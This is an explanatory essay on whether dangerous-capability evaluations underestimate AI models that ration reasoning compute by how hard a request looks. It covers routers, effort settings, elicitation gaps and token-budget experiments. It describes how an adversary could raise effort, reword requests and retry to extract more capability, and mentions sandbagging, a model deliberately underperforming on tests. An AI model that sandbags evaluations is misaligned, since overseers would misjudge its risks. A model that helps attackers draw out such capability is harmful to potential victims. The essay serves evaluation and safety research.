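# Do dangerous-capability tests underestimate AI systems that ration compute by apparent difficulty?

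## How AI systems decide how much to compute, and what capability tests try to measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and the results influence which safeguards it ships with. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a family of models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, which activated extra protections.

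Many AI products now ration computation, using more of it on some requests than on others, partly according to how difficult each request appears. A test run on such a product measures how the model performs with the amount of computation the system happened to allocate.

Suppose someone wants to break into a company's server and has a log showing that one of the server's programs crashes on certain inputs. Turning that crash into a break-in is long, difficult work. The person could paste in the log and ask, "can you get me in with this?" Or the person could name the program and its version, describe its memory protections, list the approaches that have already failed and ask for a careful analysis. The task is the same, but a system that rations compute might use a few hundred tokens of reasoning on the casual request and a hundred times as many on the technical one. An evaluator who tried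 only the casual wording and got a useless answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or had reasoned too little to show it.

Whether real tests make this mistake depends on how products set compute and on what the testers are trying to measure.

### Tokens, long attempts and parallel attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so the token count is the usual measure of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, working through the task step by step. A longer trace uses more test-time compute. An agent, a model that can also run commands or use other tools,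 uses more compute when it takes more steps too, and it has to reread a growing history at each step.

Lengthening a single attempt is serial compute. Its advantage is that later steps can build on earlier ones, so the model can notice an error and correct it. The alternative is to run many attempts in parallel and then select or combine the results. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be

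1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a crucial fact will tend to fail the same way every time. The formula also includes successes that nobody can tell apart from the failures. This matters more in biology, where an error in a protocol may surface only after long laboratory work, than in hacking, where an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit has opened the server.

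Benchmarks score repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while mean@k averages the results of all k attempts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports both, giving models ten attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition and four at each question in a set of graduate-level science questions. For an attacker who can easily check results, pass@k is the more relevant measure.

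### Routers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose which of several models would answer each request. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered the harder ones. According to OpenAI, the router based its choice on conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent. Explicit intent includes phrases such as "think hard about this", so users could get more compute by asking for it.

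OpenAI kept training the router on live data about when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Serious attempts at mass harm are presumably a tiny share of that traffic, so the router would have learned a good deal about how much reasoning ordinary users want but very little about how much a rare, dangerous task needs.

Factors other than difficulty also affected which model handled a request. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model handled further requests, however hard the question. For a time, OpenAI also used the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Developers could bypass the router by calling gpt-5-thinking directly through the API, the interface that other programs use to call a model.

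For most people, ChatGPT no longer uses the August 2025 design. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a lower-priced plan (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). Automatic switching continued elsewhere for a time. OpenAI's help article on GPT-5.5, a model from the first half of 2026, still described a fast "Instant" option that could switch to the reasoning model for complex requests. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for the amount of thought per response and gave free users a "Think" button (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

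By late 2026, the user usually chooses how much computation to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the options as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, though the available options depend on the plan. Some allocation is still automatic, and it also differs by plan. *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes reasoning that ChatGPT adds by itself while Instant is selected, but *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* states that Instant no longer switches to a higher level, except in workspaces configured for specialized medical routing.

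| ChatGPT plan, late 2026 | How the user gets more reasoning | What remains automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think option, which stays on the low-cost model GPT-5.6 Luna | No documented switch to a stronger model |
| Plus and Pro | Choice of level in the model picker | Possible move to another model at a usage limit |
| Business | Choice of level in the model picker | Extra reasoning under Instant, governed by a "Higher intelligence" setting |
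| Enterprise and Edu | Choice of level, subject to workspace controls | Switching in medical-routing workspaces; possible rerouting of older models for safety or personal finance |

### Adaptive thinking

The model itself can also act as the allocator, the part of a system that sets how much compute each request gets. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking in its Claude models. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains to developers that Claude estimates how complex each request is and reasons at length only when that seems likely to improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question without any reasoning but produce a long reasoning trace for a difficult debugging task.

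Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, combined always-on adaptive thinking with five effort levels, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the launch. According to Anthropic, the current Fable 5.2 keeps this design. "Always on" means that developers cannot switch adaptive thinking off. The model can still answer without reasoning first, and Anthropic states that no effort level guarantees reasoning before every answer. When Claude works with tools, it usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after a new user message and can skip reasoning on later ones, even at the two highest effort levels. It also tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows longer.

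Wording is also an intended way to influence how much a model reasons. Anthropic tells developers that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages reasoning and that "Answer directly without deliberating." discourages it. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing and recommends trying a more direct variant if one phrase fails.

With these controls, an evaluator can set a hard limit on Fable 5.2's total output but cannot set a minimum amount of reasoning. The API rejects requests that set a thinking budget manually, and effort levels and prompts can increase reasoning without guaranteeing a minimum. The API does return the number of tokens used for reasoning, and checking that count is probably the simplest way to catch a run in which the model reasoned very little.

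Some evidence suggests that models struggle to judge difficulty in advance. Sun and colleagues had models choose their own effort level from the task description alone, before starting work. Their choices did not consistently improve cost and accuracy compared with assigning levels at random. Adaptive thinking is more forgiving, because a model that finds a problem harder than expected can keep going. The experiment applies mainly to systems that decide once, before work starts, as a router does.

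### Effort settings and Pro modes

An effort setting is a named level that changes how much a model reasons and acts. Anthropic's *Effort* lists low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects every token the model produces, including visible text and tool calls, so an agent at low effort thinks less and makes fewer, shorter tool calls. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. The user therefore sets a general inclination, and adaptive thinking lets the model allocate compute within it. It is less certain how closely this allocation follows difficulty in practice, because effort behaved more like a fixed multiplier on computation in Sun and colleagues' measurements.

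Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide for programmers, suggests switching to a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. If Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned the job halfway, the guide suggests raising the effort level instead. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to make the same distinction with more at stake, because only the first kind of failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

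Some products offer a "Pro" mode above the ordinary effort levels. ChatGPT's gpt-5-thinking-pro was the gpt-5-thinking model run with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI took the safety results for the ordinary setting as strong proxies and did not rerun those evaluations in the parallel one. A related design divides the work among several copies. Raschka describes an "Ultra" mode of GPT-5.6 that uses four subagents at roughly the effort of the max setting, mainly to finish faster. The formula for repeated attempts does not apply to these subagents, because they split one job rather than each attempting it independently.

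Rationing by difficulty is different from the fallback, in which a safety classifier flags a request and a different, usually weaker, model answers it. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would be notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The trigger is the topic, so making a task look harder would not help an attacker get past it. But the fallback could affect a careless test much more than any effort setting could. When Anthropic ran cyberattack evaluations on Fable 5 with its classifiers blocking flagged responses, the model made no progress. This result measured the safeguards, as Anthropic made clear, and the test included no attempt to evade them. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with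 those safeguards lifted for selected users, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model at the time, according to Anthropic.

### How developers build effort into a model

Developers disclose only some of their methods for creating effort levels, and the disclosed methods differ a good deal. Sun and colleagues summarize five of them.

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a thinking budget enforced from outside, by interrupting the reasoning when the budget runs out. For DeepSeek-V4, the developer first trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), then distilled them by training one model to reproduce what they do. Kimi K3's training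 penalizes attempts that exceed a token budget set for each problem, and in agent tasks the text of tool calls counts toward the budget along with the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is given a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning.

The per-token cost shows most clearly how training can produce rationing without any router. In the standard recipe for reasoning models, as Raschka describes it, the model tries problems with checkable answers and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simplified version with a token cost would be

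reward = s − λn,

where s is 1 or 0, n is the number of tokens and λ is the price of a token. Under this rule another stretch of reasoning pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than it costs. If λ is 0.00001, then 10,000 further tokens have to add at least ten percentage points. Low effort corresponds to a high price and high effort to a low one. Training on such a reward favors stopping early on the kinds of problem where more reasoning has rarely helped, and the model has to recognize those kinds from their features, including how they read. A hard task that resembles an easy kind could then get too little reasoning. The equation only makes this possible. How often it happens is a matter for experiments.

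Sun and colleagues conclude from this variety that the same name can stand for different mechanisms, and that nothing in these training methods guarantees that a higher setting does at least as well as a lower one on each task. The mechanism also affects what an adversary would have to do. Someone running Qwen3 on their own machines can simply raise the budget at which the software interrupts the model, but undoing a learned habit of brevity takes different prompts or further training.

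Labels such as "high" are a poor guide to how much compute a model uses. In the open-weight model GLM-5.2, "high" is the lowest level at which the model reasons. It is the default on most Claude models, but the default on Claude Opus 5.5 is "medium". Anthropic points out that a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and leaves the setting blank therefore drops one level. Anthropic also calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so the same label produces a different amount of thinking in each. OpenAI tunes thinking time separately for each model, says that the times are not directly comparable, and periodically adjusts the defaults of models already in use.

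The meaning of "Pro" has changed in the same way. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, was the o3 model made to think longer, and the GPT-5 version added parallel compute. In late 2026, "Pro" can mean a different model, because OpenAI runs the levels from Instant to Extra High on GPT-6 Sol and the Pro level on GPT-6 Astra. A test result reported with a label but no token count is therefore hard to compare with other results.

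### What the tests are for

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, a number that should be at least as high as the score the model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This is a more demanding aim than that of an ordinary benchmark, which only has to record how the model performed when tested.

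Redwood Research divides capability testing into four steps, which would apply to the attack on the server roughly as follows. First, the evaluator specifies a risk metric, such as the number of companies a criminal could break into with the model's help. Second, the evaluator builds a proxy task that is safe to run, perhaps a simulated company network. The third step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance on the proxy task, and the fourth is extrapolating from that performance to the risk metric. Rationed compute interferes with elicitation, because if the model got little compute on the proxy task, the extrapolation starts from a score that isn't an upper bound on what the model can do.

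METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has published guidelines on how to elicit a model's capabilities. METR wants the score to reflect what the model could probably do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, because thieves might fine-tune a stolen model and users of a public one will try many prompts and tools. Under the guidelines, evaluators should at least train the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason step by step, give it a command line and help it manage long tasks. They should also use the best-performing version available. They improve the setup on one set of tasks, the dev set, and measure the result on another, the test set.

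The guidelines then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "real" failure has no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A "spurious" failure has little to do with underlying ability and disappears with a small amount of training, a better prompt or a bug fix. METR's examples of spurious failures include giving up or attempting only an easier version of the task with plenty of token budget left, and assuming that a task must fall within some expected range of difficulty. Using too little compute on a dangerous request because it looked easy fits this description well. If such a failure is spurious, METR instructs the evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success.

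Some failures that involve compute belong to other categories in the scheme. An agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens has a "tradeoff" problem, because telling it to hurry would hurt it on other tasks. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will take has a real limitation, whereas a consistent error in one direction suggests an easy fix. METR called these recommendations informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation using this method or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as described.

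Redwood Research also separates two purposes that elicitation can serve, and rationed compute raises a different problem for each. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, equipping or fine-tuning the model. A group of testers, called a red team, plays the attacker. To judge whether the bound holds, evaluators mostly compare the red team's labor and skill with those of real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists. On this view, the result of a casual one-line request is nearly irrelevant unless the real attacker would stop there. If an attacker can select the highest effort level, reword the request and try fifty times, the red team should do the same with a comparable token budget.

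Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to set an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behavior that the test did not. Redwood Research is mainly concerned with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, but the definition does not require intent. If the proxy tasks look routine and the deployment inputs look difficult, a model with adaptive thinking could reason for much longer in deployment than it did during the test, without anyone trying to cause this. A more skilled red team would not necessarily uncover the difference. The evaluator would have to vary how the tasks look or raise compute above any level likely in deployment.

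Both purposes assume that the deployment doesn't change. Redwood Research points out that no red team can substitute for the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps improving its methods for models whose weights are public. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as conditions change. The changes to ChatGPT between August 2025 and late 2026 show how quickly even a closed product can need retesting.

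The elicitation gap, the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance an adversary could obtain, therefore depends on the adversary as well as the model. A free ChatGPT user in late 2026 gets GPT-5.6 Luna and a Think button. A developer with an API key can set the effort level on every request and pay for as many attempts as the budget allows, although the safeguards still apply. Someone who had stolen the weights could remove the safeguards and retrain the model to reason for longer. The same test score could overstate what the free user can do and badly understate what the thief can do.

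## When rationing compute would hide a capability, and when it would not

An operator with many requests and limited hardware has to decide how much compute each request gets. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, write this as an optimization problem. For n requests x₁ to xₙ, the operator chooses amounts of compute c(xᵢ) that

maximize (1/n) Σ Metric(xᵢ; c(xᵢ)), subject to Σ c(xᵢ) ≤ B.

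Metric is a score between 0 and 1 for the result on one request, and B is the total compute available. Zuo and Zhu count compute as the number of answers the model generates, but it could also be counted in tokens.

### Why easy-looking requests get less

Suppose 100 requests have success rates per answer of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. A request with success rate p needs 1/p answers on average before one is right. An operator who stops work on each request at its first right answer therefore needs about 520 answers in total. Giving every request 100 answers, the average number the hardest one needs, takes 10,000. Zuo and Zhu prove more generally that, apart from logarithmic factors, the adaptive total grows with the sum of 1/p over all requests, while the total for equal shares grows with the number of requests times the largest 1/p. In their experiments, adaptive allocation raised the share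 of math problems with at least one right answer by up to 11.1 percentage points at the same compute.

Their method scores the answers to identify easy requests, so misleading wording would not directly affect the result. But it needs a reliable scorer, which a chat service that takes arbitrary requests usually lacks. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) instead describes predicting, from the request alone, how much each further unit of compute would improve the answer. Measuring the improvement by sampling could take more compute than the operator intends to use. With prediction, the allocation depends on apparent difficulty, and the prediction can be wrong.

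The effect of a wrong prediction can be calculated from how much each further attempt helps. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) explains that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts, another one raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^k. Suppose an operator allows another attempt only if it adds at least two percentage points. If the allocator estimates that p is 90%, it stops after two attempts, because a third would add only 0.9 points. If p is really 5%, those two attempts produce a success about 10% of the time. With the correct estimate, the same rule would have allowed eighteen attempts, which would produce a success about 60% of the time.

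A request can also get too little compute because it looks nearly impossible. If the allocator estimates p at 1%, even the first attempt falls short of the two-point threshold. Bae shows that when the budget is tight, the best fixed allocation gives most to requests of intermediate difficulty and nothing to those that look nearly impossible. The simpler rule of giving harder requests more compute works well only on workloads where the model mostly succeeds. On those, the best published version of the rule captured at least half of the attainable gain, compared with at most 13% on hard workloads. Everyday chat traffic is presumably closer to the easy workloads, so an operator has good reason to give less compute to requests that look easy.

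A rule that is efficient on average can still fail badly on a rare request, because each of n requests counts for only 1/n of the objective. If a misjudgment lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points on one request in a million, the average falls by 0.00005 points, which no operator would notice. Bae measured a much larger effect of this kind with a small Qwen model on hard math problems. The model solved 91% of the problems when attempts cycled through the unsolved ones in turn. When policies used another model's record on the same problems to direct attempts, the share solved was 4.2 or 10.9 points lower, depending on the policy, because the record was imperfect and the policies withheld attempts from the few hard problems that remained.

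Splitting compute equally across prompts protects against this kind of failure. According to *AdaBoN* (2025), when the operator knows nothing about the individual prompts, an equal split has the best worst case of any allocation fixed in advance. In the paper's two-prompt example, an adaptive rule had an expected reward of 1.87, against 1.72 for the equal split. An operator serving ordinary traffic would choose the adaptive rule, but an evaluator looking for severe misuse cares about the worst case.

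Some designs give up a little efficiency to protect against misjudging a question's difficulty. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), every question gets a small fixed budget before the system concentrates on the unresolved ones. A misjudged request then gets another chance, but only if the system can detect that it is unresolved. The experiments used the correct answers to decide this, which is harder to do in practice without those answers. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* that adaptive allocation beat uniform spending overall but gained less on the hardest of five levels of math problem, where their scoring model was less reliable.

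### A definition of the gap

People use "elicitation gap" for many kinds of shortfall. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies it to models that fail a bare test and succeed with better tools and prompts. To find out what rationing contributes, it helps to write the gap as

gap = max P(w, s, k) − M.

P(w, s, k) is the chance that the adversary gets a working result using wording w, setting s and k attempts. The setting includes the model, the effort level and any tools. The maximum runs over the combinations this adversary can use, and M is the success rate the test measured.

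Because the maximum depends on who the adversary is, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes different tests for different levels of attacker. The test for a basic attacker uses prompts that evade safeguards, while the test for an expert uses fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimization and added software. The paper also warns that a test with too little time can underestimate real adversaries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar provision from one developer's framework, in which elicitation resources are extrapolated to those of the actors in each threat model.

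The definition also clears up a disagreement about whether a test result is an upper or a lower bound. Redwood Research wants a capability evaluation to produce an upper bound, but *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a provider's result a lower bound, because someone with more compute or better software may exceed it. Both can be right, because M is a lower bound on what the model can do and also an upper bound on what a particular adversary can do with it if that adversary's gap is zero or negative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe this requirement in terms of skill in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they say evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators are probably better than amateurs at this but might not be better than states.

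Tests can greatly underestimate a model even when it does not ration compute. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory vulnerabilities. With new supporting software, Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could retry. GPT-4 Turbo was not a reasoning model and had no mechanism for rationing compute by apparent difficulty. The software accounts for 66 points of the 95-point increase, and retries account for 29.

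### Four conditions

To isolate rationing, hold the tools and the number of attempts fixed and let f(t) be the chance that one attempt with t tokens succeeds. The allocator gives wording w an amount a(w). Let d be the amount it would give if it judged the difficulty correctly, and m the most that the adversary can obtain for one attempt. On one test item, misjudged difficulty contributes

f(min(d, m)) − f(a(w))

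to the gap. The smaller of d and m appears because compute that the adversary cannot obtain adds nothing to the threat. For this difference to be positive, four things have to hold together:

1. The test runs through the allocator, so that a(w) sets the compute.
2. The item looks easier than it is, so that a(w) is smaller than d.
3. The adversary can obtain more compute than the item received, so that m is larger than a(w).
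4. More compute helps on this task, so that f is higher at the larger amount.

If the evaluator bypasses the allocator, a(w) has no effect on the score. A low fixed budget would still produce a gap, but the evaluator's choice of budget would be the cause. If the allocator judges the item correctly, a(w) equals d and the adversary gains nothing by making the task look harder. An adversary who can get no more compute than the test item received does no better than the test. If the model lacks a fact that reasoning cannot supply, f is flat and extra tokens do not help.

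How often these conditions hold together is an empirical question. The measured effects of larger budgets help show whether compute helps, and rewording experiments help show whether allocators misjudge difficulty. Bae offers some indirect evidence on misjudgment. When Gemini and Claude models rated the difficulty of 128 math problems from the text alone, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with Llama-3-70B's success rates, but under 0.4 with those of the much weaker Pythia models. The text seems to be a fair but far from perfect guide to what a strong model finds hard. A frontier model judging difficulty for itself may do better. Many test items are also detailed technical specifications, which probably look hard, so an allocator might give them more compute than an attacker's hurried message.

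The formula assumes that wording affects success only through compute. But a technical request often contains useful facts, such as the version of a program, which would help however much compute the system used. Comparing casual and technical wordings therefore overstates the effect of rationing unless both contain the same information.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model completes a task 5% of the time with 2,000 tokens, 40% with 32,000 and 60% at the top effort setting. By default, the system uses 2,000 tokens when the task is worded casually and 32,000 when it is worded technically. If half the test items use each wording, an evaluator measures a success rate of 22.5%, the average of 5% and 40%.

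| What the adversary does | Success rate | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once in the casual wording | 5% | −17.5 |
| Asks once in the technical wording | 40% | 17.5 |
| Asks once at top effort | 60% | 37.5 |
| Makes five independent attempts at top effort and can check each result | 99% | 76.5 |

The last success rate is 1 − 0.4^5, since all five attempts have to fail for the adversary to fail.

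An evaluator who sets top effort measures 60% for either wording. This removes the 37.5 points of the largest gap that come from limited compute within one attempt, but not the 39 points that come from retries. Misjudged difficulty accounts for only 17.5 of the 37.5 points, because an allocator that recognized both wordings as hard would give each 32,000 tokens and the test would measure 40%. The other 20 points come from a default setting that saves compute, and they would remain even if the allocator never made a mistake.

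How much of the gain is credited to rationing and how much to retries depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator first adds five checked attempts per item at the compute the system chooses, the average rises from 22.5% to about 57%, a gain of 35 points. Top effort then adds about 42 points. Neither order is more correct, because compute and retries partly substitute for each other. An adversary limited to the casual wording could make sixteen attempts with the tokens used by one technical attempt, and would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 40% for the single technical attempt. Rationing does little to stop someone who can easily retry, so long as the attempts are independent and the results are easy to check.

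### When retries help less

The 99% figure is based on a 60% chance of success on each attempt at this particular task. If 60% is instead an average over many tasks, retries help less. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the others, five attempts still give 60%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula for independent attempts is an upper bound whenever success rates vary across tasks. On two math benchmarks, they found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same problem, mostly because some problems are much harder than others. With a correlation of 0.5 and the beta distribution they use to model difficulty, five attempts at an average rate of 60% would succeed on about 83% of tasks.

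Repeated attempts at the same problem showed almost no correlation. When a small Llama model worked on the same problems in five separate sessions, its success rate on each problem barely changed beyond sampling noise. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) likewise treats attempts at one problem as independent, with a success rate that differs between problems. So an attacker with one fixed target can probably use the simple formula, which assumes that every attempt starts afresh, as a first approximation. However, short math answers are weak evidence about long hacking attempts, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

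Most of the benefit of retries disappears if nobody can check the results. An adversary who receives five plans for a biological weapon and has to pick one at random is back to the 60% success rate of a single attempt. Voting helps a little when the answers are short enough to compare. If every attempt gives either the right answer or the same wrong one, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, so the benefit of retries falls from 39 percentage points to 8. Under the same assumption, voting makes things worse when the success rate per attempt is below half. At 40% per attempt, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Wrong answers usually differ from one another, which makes voting more useful than this, but it can still miss many right answers. In Bay and Yearick's data, 256 attempts produced at least one right answer on 88% of problems, while the most common answer was right on only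 45%.

Imperfect checks matter more when compute is low. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 5% of incorrect ones. At top effort, about 97% of accepted results are correct. With the casual wording, only 51% of accepted results are correct, because incorrect results are much more common. Bae found the same problem on tasks that models solved between 1% and 9% of the time, where accepting 5% of incorrect results removed nearly all the benefit of directing attempts well. An adversary who makes up for rationed compute with many low-compute attempts therefore needs a much more accurate check than one who can run a few high-compute attempts.

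### Can the evaluator just choose the maximum?

An evaluator with direct access can respond by setting effort to its maximum. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from low to max for developers, and Anthropic recommends max for measuring a model's ceiling. METR's elicitation guidelines already listed more inference-time compute among the features METR expected AI labs' own agents to have.

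The reply is mostly right for a developer's own testers and for outside evaluators with API access and enough money. In the example, they measure 60% whatever the wording, and they can run the five attempts too. Any remaining gap comes from the adversary having better tools, more money or more skill. Separately, maximum effort does not always give the best performance.

An evaluator who has only the consumer product may be unable to use as much compute as an adversary. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Pro only on eligible ChatGPT plans, so a researcher with a free account cannot choose the compute that a paying adversary gets. An academic group has a milder version of the same problem if it can afford the API but not thousands of long runs at the top setting.

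The reply is also incomplete for models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which have no setting that guarantees a minimum amount of reasoning. Even a numerical budget may not help. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the token budget for models with manual control as a target, and notes that Claude may stop reasoning well before reaching it. Such a model could still stop early on a hard task that looks easy. The evaluator also has to raise the limit on total output, because thinking and the visible response both count toward it, and an agent at maximum effort may otherwise run out of tokens before it finishes.

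A developer could go further and train the model to reason for longer. Redwood Research argues that training removes underperformance if the behavior appears on the training tasks and the training signal penalizes it. A model that thinks too little about easy-looking tasks should do so often in ordinary work, so examples would be easier to find than examples of deliberate sandbagging. Providing the right training signal is harder, because a reward that penalizes every token encourages brevity. The developer would have to reduce that penalty for the version used in the test.

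Someone who steals the weights can do the same, and Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators then lose most of their advantage. If the adversary is instead a casual user on a cheap plan, the evaluator should test the product as it ships, including the allocator.

An evaluator who cannot control compute has to be especially careful in interpreting failures. In the worked example, twenty failures in a row would happen 36% of the time with the casual wording, but only about once in 90 million series at top effort. Such a run is therefore weak evidence of inability with the casual wording but overwhelming evidence at top effort. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability to see how often the procedure reveals it. For a product that rations compute, the reference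 model would have to sit behind the same allocator. A control run through the API at maximum effort would confirm that the tasks and scoring work, but a router could still be giving the model under test too little compute.

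## What larger token budgets reveal

Rationing can hide a capability only if the model would have done better with more compute. The most direct way to test this is to give the same model a larger token budget and count the additional tasks it solves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run several such experiments. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest, which covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

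### How the experiment worked

In the main part of the study, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software, and FrontierMath contains expert-level math problems. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines. The hard version of HealthBench contains health questions, with answers graded against criteria written by physicians. They also added earlier AISI data on two cyber tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

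Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. The cap on one attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. These caps count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, so a budget of 10 million tokens allows far less than 10 million tokens of reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro's highest usual limit, 250 turns, comes to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, and most of those are presumably history that the agent rereads.

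Several features of the setup helped models use such large budgets. When an attempt's working history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. In the feedback condition, the model learned whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other condition, it learned only that the software had saved its answer. If the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the software ended the attempt. The cyber tests used only the feedback condition.

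### Reading the curve

The main result for each model is a capability curve, which plots performance against tokens used. For attempt i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the first correct answer arrived. The curve for N attempts is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the correct answer arrived within t tokens and 0 if it did not. Suppose one attempt succeeds at 200,000 tokens, another at 3 million, another at 8 million, and a fourth never does. The curve stands at 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. An evaluator with a limit of 1 million would have reported 25%.

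A curve built this way cannot fall. If a model finds the right answer at 900,000 tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 1.5 million, the attempt still counts as a success. In the condition without feedback, this credits answers that a user might not have been able to pick out. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in that condition, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer tended to keep it.

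The lower end of the curve also comes from long attempts that were cut off afterwards at fewer tokens. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked faster, so the curve may somewhat exaggerate how much a larger budget adds.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their own caps with success at budgets typical of published evaluations. They averaged the gains across models and both feedback conditions. The last column below shows each gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

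| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (in its own points) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

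The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving when they reached the cap, at a rate closer to that on FrontierMath than on SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing.

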